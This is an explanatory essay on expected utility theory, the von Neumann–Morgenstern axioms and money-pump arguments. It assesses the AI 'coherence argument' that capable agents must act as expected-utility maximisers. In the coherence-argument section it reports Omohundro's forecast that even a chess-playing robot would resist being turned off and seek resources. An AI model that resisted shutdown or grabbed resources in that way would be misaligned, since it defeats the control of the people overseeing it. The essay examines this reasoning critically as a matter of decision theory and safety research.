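# Coherence arguments, utility functions, and how much an agent loses by not maximising expected utility

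## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem prove?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent (anything that chooses among options, such as a person, firm or computer program) assigns each possible outcome a number called a utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if it followed this procedure.

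Since 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have used this mathematics to argue that a capable agent will come to act as if it maximised the expected value of one consistent utility function, whatever its designers intended. They reason that an agent whose choices do not fit the pattern will waste things it values, and that a capable agent will avoid such waste. If they are right, people can know something about how very advanced machines will behave before anyone has built one. Whether they are right depends in good part on what von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed and proved.

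### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, in as much detail as matters to the agent. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, whether or not any gambling is involved. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which is a lottery with a 0.2 probability of staying dry and a 0.8 probability of getting wet. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

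The agent's preferences are comparisons between lotteries. Write $L \succeq M$ when the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$. If $L \succeq M$ holds and $M \succeq L$ does not, the agent strictly prefers $L$, written $L \succ M$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. Bales takes these preferences to be facts about what the agent would choose if offered both lotteries. That reading suits a question about how machines will act, because it doesn't require a view on whether machines want things the way people do.

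An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Utility is a score on outcomes, and it differs from money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a choice between a certain 1 million dollars and a 90% chance of 5 million. The gamble has the higher expected payout, 4.5 million, yet most people take the sure million. That choice is consistent with maximising expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning 5 million has a utility of 1, the gamble's expected utility is 0.9, so the sure million is better whenever its utility is above 0.9. This is the case for someone whose life would be improved much more by the first million than by the next four.

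### The four axioms

Suppose an agent faces three outcomes: a week in Rome ($A$), a weekend at the seaside ($B$) and staying at home ($C$). It strictly prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. The expression $pL + (1-p)M$ stands for the lottery that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $M$ otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in a common modern form, are these:

1. **Completeness.** For all lotteries $L$ and $M$, either $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$, or both. Offered Rome or the seaside, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent; it never finds the two impossible to rank.
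2. **Transitivity.** If $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$. An agent that ranks Rome above the seaside and the seaside above home also ranks Rome above home.
3. **Continuity.** If $L \succ M \succ N$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N$. The agent would give up a sure seaside weekend for a high enough chance of Rome, with home as the risk, and would keep the weekend if the chance were low enough.
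4. **Independence.** If $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ for every lottery $N$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Since the agent prefers Rome to the seaside, it also prefers a coin toss between Rome and home to a coin toss between the seaside and home.

The four axioms constrain only how preferences fit together, so an agent that prefers Rome to home and an agent that prefers home to Rome can both satisfy them. They still rule out many patterns of preference. An agent that refuses to run any risk of $C$, however tiny, to get $A$ instead of $B$ violates continuity. An agent with a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved, violates completeness.

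### The theorem and its proof

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey addressed to mathematicians, gives the theorem for a finite set of outcomes $\Omega$. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, there is a function $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

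where $L(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$ in lottery $L$. Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem: preferences that obey certain axioms can be described by a utility function.

The converse also holds and is easy to prove. Suppose some $u$ represents the agent's preferences. Any two numbers can be compared, so the preferences are complete. The relation "at least as large as" is transitive, so the preferences are too. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by $p$, which doesn't change its sign, so independence holds. Expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so continuity holds. An agent who breaks even one axiom therefore does not maximise expected utility under any utility function.

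Deriving $u$ from the axioms takes more work, and the construction explains why utilities are multiplied by probabilities. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, von Neumann and Morgenstern's great insight was to start with preferences over lotteries and deduce preferences over outcomes from them.

With finitely many outcomes and a complete, transitive ranking, some outcome is best and some outcome is worst, here $A$ and $C$. If the agent is indifferent between these two, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome the same number. Otherwise, set $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$. We can then measure other outcomes against gambles between $A$ and $C$, because independence guarantees that a higher chance of $A$ always makes such a gamble better. Moving probability from $C$ to $A$ replaces a worse outcome with a better one and leaves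 the rest of the gamble unchanged.

We can now find the utility of $B$ by comparing it with these gambles. The agent prefers the gamble to $B$ when the chance of $A$ is close to 1, and prefers $B$ when the chance is close to 0. As the chance falls from 1, by continuity there is no last point at which the gamble is strictly better and no first point at which it is strictly worse. So at some point it is neither, and by completeness the agent is indifferent there. The chance of $A$ at that point is the utility of $B$. If the agent is indifferent between the seaside weekend and a 60% chance of Rome, with home otherwise, then $u(B) = 0.6$.

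It remains to score lotteries that contain $B$. Suppose the agent must choose between:

- a 50% chance of $B$, otherwise $C$;
- a 25% chance of $A$, otherwise $C$.

The agent is indifferent between $B$ and a 60% chance of $A$. By independence, replacing $B$ with that gamble in the first lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The first lottery then amounts to a $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ chance of $A$, with $C$ otherwise. Since 30% is more than 25%, the agent prefers the first lottery. The same replacement works for every outcome in every lottery, and the resulting total chance of $A$ is $\sum L(\omega)u(\omega)$, the expected utility. On this scale, the agent values a lottery with an expected utility of 0.3 the same as a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst.

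The replacement turns a two-stage gamble into a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities, which assumes that the two are equivalent, as the definition of a lottery treats them. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw, or values feeling certain before the draw, has preferences that this set-up cannot express unless the description of the outcome includes the feeling. Yudkowsky concedes that valuing certainty for its own sake falls outside the formalism, though he thinks it is a poor guide when the stakes are millions of dollars or human lives.

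### Why the scale is arbitrary

The values 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes were chosen for convenience. If $A$ has utility 100 and $C$ has utility 20 instead, $B$ has utility $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$. The first lottery above then has an expected utility of 44 and the second 40, so their ranking doesn't change. In general, $u$ is unique up to replacement by $au + b$ with $a > 0$, so only the zero point and the size of the unit are free, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

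Squaring the original utilities, for instance, would keep $A$ above $B$ above $C$ but give $B$ a utility of 0.36. The first lottery would then be worth 0.18 and the second 0.25, which reverses the agent's choice. A utility function therefore contains more information than a ranking of outcomes. It also fixes the ratios between differences in utility, so $B$ is 60% of the way from $C$ to $A$ on every admissible scale. The absolute level carries no information. Yudkowsky points out that it is meaningless to ask how much utility a person has scored by the end of a life, because one could add a million to the figure without changing anything else. For the same reason, the theorem provides no way to compare one agent's utility with another's.

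### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes an agent's choices, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices. Bales distinguishes two claims: that an AI system contains an explicit utility function, calculates the expected utility of each available act and picks the highest, and that the system merely behaves as if it did. Only the second follows from the axioms. An agent that looked up the right choice for every pair of lotteries in a long table would satisfy them without doing any arithmetic. Economists have long allowed for this. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that an individual possesses, or "acts as if possessing", a utility function of this kind.

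The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent values. Any assignment of numbers to outcomes yields preferences that satisfy all four axioms, so the utility could track wealth, world peace or the number of chess games won. The theorem doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome either. Levine suggests that an outcome might be an entire trajectory, meaning everything that happens from the first step to the last. This freedom greatly affects whether having a utility function implies having goals in the ordinary sense.

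An expected-utility maximiser need not always want more, although the word "maximiser" suggests that it does. With finitely many outcomes, every utility function has a highest and a lowest value, and it can take any shape between them. Suppose an agent can end up with anything from zero to ten apples. Its utility equals the number of apples up to three and stays at 3 after that, so three apples is its satiation point, the amount beyond which utility stops rising. The agent is indifferent between three apples and ten. It prefers three apples for certain to a 90% chance of ten and a 10% chance of none, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. These preferences satisfy all the axioms, so the agent is an expected-utility maximiser even though it never wants more than three apples.

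Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as they are for a roulette wheel. The statistician Leonard Savage later dealt with cases like a horse race, where they are not. He started from preferences over acts whose results depend on the true state of the world, imposed a longer list of axioms, and derived both a utility function and a probability function from the preferences. Roughly, an agent that would rather stake a prize on one horse than on another counts as thinking the first more likely to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* therefore distinguishes between probabilities as objective chances, in von Neumann and Morgenstern, and as degrees of belief, in Savage.

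The theorem and its proof involve no losses, trades or adversaries, which is the most important point for the prediction about machines. If an agent breaks independence, the theorem implies only that no utility function represents its preferences by expected utility. It does not show whether the agent is worse off as a result.

### The coherence argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to connect the two. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, observed that von Neumann, Savage and their successors began with a list of axioms that a rational agent had to accept. He thought it hard to argue that a system with a complicated evolutionary history would happen to obey these axioms, and a much stronger argument to show that violating them harms the system. So he recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that wastes an agent's resources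 by the agent's own standards, and claimed as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on the architecture of von Neumann's economics. On this basis, Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its builders designed it very carefully.

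These works sometimes treat the mathematics and the claim about losses as one result. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) said the expected utility theorem shows that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation. The claim about exploitation is Omohundro's addition and is not part of the theorem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form, which uses dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Yudkowsky appeals to a large family of "coherence theorems", all of which, he holds, link avoiding dominated strategies to having consistent utilities and probabilities.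 He adds in a footnote that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, and that no mathematician would count them as proofs.

Stated with its parts separated, the coherence argument has three premises:

1. An agent whose preferences break any of the four axioms is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies.
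3. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility.

Therefore a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only the third premise. The first premise needs a separate argument for each axiom, and money pumps are supposed to provide those arguments.

The second premise is a forecast, which Omohundro supported with a story about a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. He reasoned that evolution removes only the weaknesses that an animal's surroundings have exposed, and few birds evolved around shiny bumpers. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for weaknesses that nothing had yet exposed, and would have a reason to remove them all. Omohundro was reasoning about a hypothetical machine,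 not reporting observations of one, and in the 2008 lecture he added the condition that removing an irrationality must not take too many resources. Yudkowsky likewise grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. He replies that people could not spot the remaining lapses in a machine much more intelligent than they are, so the machine would still look coherent to them. That may well be right, but it supports a weaker conclusion, about how a machine appears to less capable observers.

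Bales adds the condition that knowing a system acts as if it maximised expected utility must help people make useful predictions about what it will do. The axioms alone do not guarantee this, because they permit so many utility functions. Omohundro had to assume a particular utility function, such as the number of chess games a robot wins, to get from "this robot maximises expected utility" to "this robot will resist being turned off". Under that function, being turned off is a very bad outcome.

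## Does an agent that breaks the axioms lose anything it values?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) looks for the kind of money pump that the coherence argument needs and finds one for every axiom except continuity. He concludes that agents with preferences that can be exploited in this way are irrational. Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to predict what capable machines will do, and an argument can succeed in showing that an agent is irrational but fail to predict what machines will do, or the reverse.

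Completeness raises separate problems, so suppose for now that the agent can rank every pair of options but breaks one of the other three axioms.

### Transitivity

A woman is choosing between coffee with one lump of sugar ($A$), two lumps ($B$) and three lumps ($C$). She can't taste the difference between $A$ and $B$, or between $B$ and $C$, so in each of those pairs she prefers the cup with less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between $A$ and $C$, and she prefers $C$ because it is sweeter. She therefore prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$.

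Suppose that each of these preferences is worth at least a few cents to her, and that she starts with $A$. A trader offers her $C$ for $A$ and one cent, and she accepts. He then offers $B$ for $C$ and one cent, and finally $A$ for $B$ and one cent. She accepts both offers and ends up with the cup she started with and three cents less, and the trader can then repeat the three offers.

The example assumes that the agent will always pay some small amount for something she strictly prefers. Without that assumption, she could avoid the loss by never paying for anything. Gustafsson also insists that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because people often lose money to others who know more than they do, and such losses needn't reveal any fault in their preferences.

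But if she knows which offers are coming, she can avoid the loss by backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back from there. She would accept the last offer if she reached it, so accepting $B$ would leave her with $A$ at a total cost of three cents. She would rather keep $C$ at a cost of one cent, so she would refuse $B$. The opening offer therefore amounts to swapping $A$ for $C$ at a price of one cent, which she is happy to pay. She makes that one trade and stops. Critics of money pumps often say that an agent with foresight would refuse to start trading, but in either case she doesn't pay for something she could have kept for free.

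Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The woman again starts with $A$, and the trader tells her what he will do:

1. He will offer to go away for one cent, leaving her with $A$.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to swap $A$ for $B$ at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap $A$ for $C$ at no charge, and then leave.

If she reached the offer of $C$, she would take it, so refusing $B$ would leave her with $C$. She prefers $B$ to $C$, so she would take $B$. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore leave her with $B$. She prefers $A$ to $B$ by more than a cent, so she pays. She could have kept $A$ for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she foresees what she would choose later.

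Wlodek Rabinowicz described an earlier pump that works against agents with foresight in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), but it relied on backward induction, which usually assumes that an agent would go on choosing rationally, and trusting itself to do so, even after an irrational choice. This is hard to defend, because an agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz set out to remove this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). In the new pump, the agent's rational choice is to pay at once, which ends the series, so the argument needs only the assumption that an agent trusts itself as long as it has made no mistakes. If a rational agent could reach the offer of $C$, it would accept, which would make refusing $B$ a mistake, so a rational agent never reaches that offer. The same reasoning shows that it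 never reaches the offer of $B$.

One might object that paying the cent is sensible, because the woman can't rely on herself to refuse the later offers and so can't get $A$ for free. Gustafsson agrees that her choice is rational given her preferences, but replies that he is criticising the preferences themselves, which are the reason she can't rely on herself.

An agent can also break transitivity without having a strict cycle. Suppose it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ but is indifferent between $C$ and $A$. Let $A^-$ be $A$ minus one cent. If the loss is small enough, the agent still prefers $A^-$ to $B$. If the loss also breaks the tie between $A$ and $C$, the agent prefers $C$ to $A^-$, and $A^-$, $B$ and $C$ form a strict cycle that the trader can exploit as before.

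Someone who doubts transitivity might doubt that the cent breaks the tie, so Gustafsson adds an argument that doesn't need this step. It uses three gambles whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
| $G_2$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
| $G_3$ | $C$ | $A$ | $B$ |

The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, and it finds $C$ as good as $A$. So $G_1$ is at least as good as $G_2$ in every event (column) and better in some. The same holds for $G_2$ against $G_3$, and for $G_3$ against $G_1$. An agent that prefers one gamble to another whenever the first is never worse and sometimes better therefore strictly prefers $G_1$ to $G_2$, $G_2$ to $G_3$, and $G_3$ to $G_1$, which is a cycle.

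### Independence

Independence is the axiom that people most often break on reflection as well as by accident. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to a pattern of which this is a simple version:

- Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000.
- Most people also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) offered 95 people hypothetical choices with these numbers, 80% took the sure 3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000.

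No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $4,000 has a utility of 1, preferring the sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 requires $u(3000) > 0.8$. Preferring a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 requires $0.2 > 0.25 \times u(3000)$, which means $u(3000) < 0.8$. Each option in the second choice gives a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Independence requires the preference to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same chance of nothing.

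*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a switch to turn a similar pattern into a money pump. With the numbers above, the agent faces a draw in one minute that gives it a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of going on to a prize round. The prize is $3,000 if the switch is at $S$, and an 80% chance of $4,000 if it is at $R$. The switch starts at $S$.

Before the draw, the agent prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so it pays a cent to move the switch to $R$. If it then reaches the prize round, it prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to $S$.

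| | No prize round (75%) | Prize round (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $0 | $3,000 |
| Switch, then switch back | $0 minus 1 cent | $3,000 minus 2 cents |

The agent has done worse in both columns than if it had left the switch alone, so its strategy is dominated. It ranks the two prizes differently depending on whether it still faces the 75% chance of nothing, even though its tastes haven't changed during the minute.

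As with the coffee, an agent with foresight avoids the loss in this version. It expects to move the switch back later and sees that the first cent would buy nothing, so it leaves the switch at $S$ and pays nothing. An agent that predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed in this way is using sophisticated choice.

Gustafsson has a second money pump for agents that choose in this way. The switch starts at $R$, so the agent holds the 20% chance of $4,000, which it prefers. The trader says that if the agent reaches the prize round, he will let it move the switch to $S$ for free. He also offers to lock the switch at $R$ now for one cent. The agent knows that it would move the switch in the prize round, so without the lock it effectively holds a 25% chance of $3,000, which it likes less than a 20% chance of $4,000. It therefore pays the cent. If it had refused the lock and later left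 the switch at $R$, it would have had the same gamble and kept the cent, whatever the draw.

Whether the cent is wasted depends on the agent's alternatives. People buy commitment devices of this kind, such as savings accounts that penalise early withdrawal, and they may be right to do so given what they expect of themselves. The agent prefers the result to what would have happened if it hadn't paid. It loses only compared with a plan that it could carry out but wouldn't. Gustafsson counts that plan as available because the agent could follow it intentionally, and he blames the agent's preferences for its failure to do so.

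The economist Peter Hammond (1988) gave a different argument, which doesn't depend on the agent losing money. He held that an agent's behaviour should depend on the consequences it can bring about and not on how a decision tree arranges them. A sophisticated agent with Allais's preferences violates this requirement. It takes a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 when offered a single choice between them, but ends up with the 25% chance of $3,000 when the same prospects come in stages and it can switch for free in the prize round. Hammond also required the agent to choose in any later part of a tree as it would if the tree began there. He showed that these requirements, applied to all possible trees, imply independence. A defender of Allais's preferences can reject the requirements, and capable agents have no obvious need to meet them so far as they go beyond avoiding losses.

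The pump with the lock also proves slightly less than the theorem needs. It works against an agent that prefers one prize to another but reverses that preference when both are diluted, whereas the axiom also forbids becoming indifferent when both are diluted. Gustafsson deals with this case by taking a cent off the preferred prize, which the agent still prefers to the other. Because the agent was indifferent between the original diluted prizes, it now prefers the diluted version of the other prize, and the pump can exploit this reversal. This step requires transitivity, completeness and the assumption that making a possible prize worse makes the gamble worse.

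### Keeping to a plan

An agent can also avoid these losses through what the philosopher Edward McClennen named resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when facing the later choice afresh. In the last example, it refuses to pay for the lock, reaches the prize round, and leaves the switch at $R$ because that was the plan. It gets the gamble it wanted and keeps its cent. The coffee drinker can do the same by deciding to refuse all three offers and then refusing them.

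Money-pump arguments rule this out for a rational agent by assuming a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, on which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it turned down earlier. He defends the principle by asking how an agent could manage to be resolute, and he distinguishes six answers in the literature.

The most direct answer is that the agent acts against its preference. In the prize round it prefers the sure $3,000, all things considered, and takes the gamble anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational. The plan served the agent's ends when the agent made it, but by the prize round the agent has already got past the 75% chance of winning nothing, and it can now get something it prefers to carrying out the plan.

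The agent might follow its plan because adopting it changed its preferences, so that it really does prefer the gamble when it gets there. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because if an agent has to give up its original preferences to avoid a loss, there was something wrong with them. Alternatively, the plan might make the agent unable to do anything else. Gustafsson replies that people who make plans can generally depart from them, and that removing one's own later options is an extra choice that the original problem didn't include. A trader could also describe a problem in which changing one's preferences or binding oneself costs more than paying the cent.

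An agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, either as part of its ordinary preferences or through a higher-order preference for steadfastness. The outcomes would then be "the gamble, having kept to the plan" and "the sure money, having broken it", and the agent could prefer the first without contradiction. Gustafsson objects that this is an attachment to sunk costs. He argues that any reasons for the plan no longer apply, and that having made it is not a reason to keep to it.

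He needs some such restriction, because if any difference in an agent's history could count as a difference in outcome, one could redescribe every apparent violation as consistent with the axioms, and they would rule nothing out. His rule is that two outcomes count as the same if and only if it would be irrational to care which of them one gets. That rule is usable in a theory of rationality but much less help in predicting what a machine will do, because a designer or a training process could produce a system that cares about keeping to its plans, whether or not that is rational.

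In the remaining, more modest version, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help with the coffee or the switch, where the agent strictly prefers to depart, but it matters for agents that can't rank every pair of options.

Gustafsson's objections are reasonable as claims about rationality, and the one about acting against one's own preference seems the strongest. But they do not show that a resolute agent loses anything. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepts that such an agent cannot be exploited. He denies only that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality in action should be judged choice by choice. Only the point about exploitation matters for the coherence argument. A machine that forms plans and keeps to them can have Allais's preferences when offered a single choice, and can still go through both switch problems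 without wasting money.

Bales reads preferences as facts about choice, which makes it unclear what it means for a machine to act against its preferences. A machine that leaves the switch at $R$ because of an earlier plan may have preferences that depend on its history. If we include that history in the outcomes, its choices might satisfy the axioms. But we could then predict much less about what the machine will do from the claim that it maximises expected utility.

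### Continuity

Someone breaks the continuity axiom if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second bar.

The nearest thing to a money pump starts by giving the person a gamble that almost always yields two candy bars and very occasionally yields death. A trader then offers to remove the risk for one cent. The person accepts, because they prefer two bars minus a cent to one bar, and one bar to any gamble that includes death. Bales points out that the person will pay the same cent to remove a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller risk. He calls this quasi-exploitation because the person has not suffered a sure loss. They have paid a cent to remove a small risk of death, and occasionally that will save their life.

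Gustafsson also describes the opposite case, an agent that wants some wonderful outcome so much that it will pay a fixed amount for any chance of it, however tiny. To condemn either agent, he needs a new principle, roughly that one shouldn't pay a fixed amount when the payment will almost certainly buy nothing. He finds this principle compelling but concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle that one shouldn't pay for what one could keep for free. An agent that values the wonderful outcome infinitely more than anything else should be willing to pay any finite amount for a tiny chance of it, which he calls fanatical.

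An agent that breaks continuity may pay a cent to remove a risk of death, however small the risk. This may be fanatical, but it isn't a dominated strategy, and it would be hard to detect. An expected-utility maximiser that dreaded death enough would also pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-million risk, though it would stop paying at some still smaller risk. However many such purchases one observed, some expected-utility maximiser would have made all of them.

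Bales doubts that capable machines would avoid quasi-exploitation. He imagines an AI system designed to promote wellbeing that treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and accept a fixed loss to reduce any chance of it. The system still wouldn't be easy to cheat, because if a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether spending the money another way offered a better chance of infinite value.

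He suggests two better responses. One is to drop continuity and use a more general theory, since mathematicians have shown how to model agents without it. In the simplest such models, an agent ranks its utility functions by priority and consults a lower one only to break ties. The other is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and remember that no money pump supports it. Of the three axioms, continuity probably matters least to the prediction. An agent with a strict order of priorities still maximises the expected value of its top priority. Ties at the top would be rare, because almost every act slightly changes the risk of death.

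### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has replied to Yudkowsky and others that there are no coherence theorems. He means no theorem states that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices can be described as maximising expected utility.

On that definition he appears to be right. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they are not theorems about agents in general, because they need assumptions about what an agent can foresee, what it will pay for, what counts as a different outcome and whether it can keep to a plan. A critic can accept all the mathematics and still reject one of these assumptions.

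One reply is that this depends on a narrow definition of the term. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses it more broadly, so that a result about consistent probabilities alone would count, and such results exist. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell two tickets at fixed prices, one that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and one that pays $1 if it lands tails. If the prices are 60 cents and 70 cents, a customer can sell the bookmaker one of each for $1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the customer pays the bookmaker $1 and the bookmaker loses 30 cents whichever way the coin lands. If the prices add up to less than $1, the customer can make a sure profit by buying both tickets, so the bookmaker is protected from a sure loss only when the prices add up to exactly $1.

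Arguments of this form, called Dutch book arguments, are good evidence that an agent's betting odds should behave like probabilities, but they give no evidence about whether its preferences satisfy independence or continuity. Yudkowsky's use of the word is therefore defensible under the broader definition, but that definition doesn't prove the premise that the coherence argument needs. Supporting that premise requires combining several results and defending the assumptions that connect them.

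It also matters whether those assumptions describe a rational agent or an actual machine. Gustafsson holds that a rational agent's preferences must not get it into trouble in any possible situation, so his argument doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever meet the trader with the coffee. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But a forecast about machines has to consider how likely exploitation is. Bales observes that being immune to exploitation that never happens has no benefit, and that an exploiter would have to know the machine's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. He nevertheless finds it plausible that the existing arguments for transitivity and independence carry over from rational agents to advanced AI systems, though he doesn't defend this at length.

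The arguments so far have all assumed completeness. Without it, Gustafsson can still rule out strict cycles and the outright reversal of preference in Allais's pattern. But his arguments for full transitivity, for continuity, and for the form of independence that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires all depend on completeness.

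## Must an agent be able to rank every pair of options?

The coherence argument must also show that a capable agent would lose something by leaving some pairs of options unranked, which violates the completeness axiom.

Economists have long doubted the completeness axiom. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom. Aumann thought that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is also hard to accept as a standard for rational people. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives many reasons why a comparison might stay unresolved, including unclear options, lack of time and the amount of computation needed. An agent in that position will still choose something, but its choice needn't express a preference. So the fact that everyone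 has to choose in the end, which people often cite in defence of completeness, doesn't show that an agent can rank every pair of options.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one of them if it gains an eleventh bill. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person might have no preference between these, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar. That person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

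Let $A$ be the egg, $A^+$ the egg with a dollar, and $B$ the album. The person prefers $A^+$ to $A$, but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. If they were indifferent between $A$ and $B$, transitivity would require them to prefer $A^+$ to $B$, and they don't. We also can't represent the missing preference by giving $A$ and $B$ the same utility. We would then have to give $B$ and $A^+$ the same utility too, which would make $u(A^+) = u(A)$, although the person prefers $A^+$ to $A$.

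We can't tell which attitude someone has from a single choice between the egg and the album. We would have to repeat the choice with the dollar added to the egg. If they sometimes still take the album, but always take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, they probably have a gap.

### Several utility functions instead of one

One utility function can't represent a gap, but several can. Suppose we score each option once for its market value and once for its sentimental value. The egg with the dollar scores higher than the egg alone on market value and the same on sentiment, so the person prefers it. The album scores lower than both on market value but higher on sentiment, so the person doesn't rank it against either.

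In general, an agent with a set $U$ of utility functions finds one lottery at least as good as another when every function in the set agrees:

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences satisfying the standard axioms other than completeness have a representation of this kind if the set of outcomes is a compact metric space, as every finite set is. They also showed that the set $U$ of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense. If $U$ contains only one function, the formula reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

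In the essay *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth interpreted the set of utility functions as a committee. Each member has one function and can veto any change that would lower it, so a committee that holds either the egg or the album keeps it. He was thinking partly of financial markets, in which each trader might maximise utility even though the market as a whole does not. The veto is an extra assumption, because the formula doesn't specify what an agent does when its utility functions disagree. The agent might keep what it has or choose at random.

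### A money pump that the agent can decline

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson uses it in his argument for completeness. Let $A^-$ be the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ and has a gap between $B$ and each of them. It starts with $A$ and knows that it will face these choices:

1. At node 1, it can keep $A$, which ends the series, or swap $A$ for $B$.
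2. If it swaps, it reaches node 2, where it can keep $B$ or swap $B$ for $A^-$.

At node 2, the agent prefers neither option, so its preferences permit both. At node 1, it foresees that swapping will leave it with $B$ or $A^-$. It prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but not to $B$, so its preferences permit it to swap at node 1 too. If it swaps both times, it ends up with the egg and one dollar less, although it could have kept the egg without paying. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each node would swap both times a quarter of the time.

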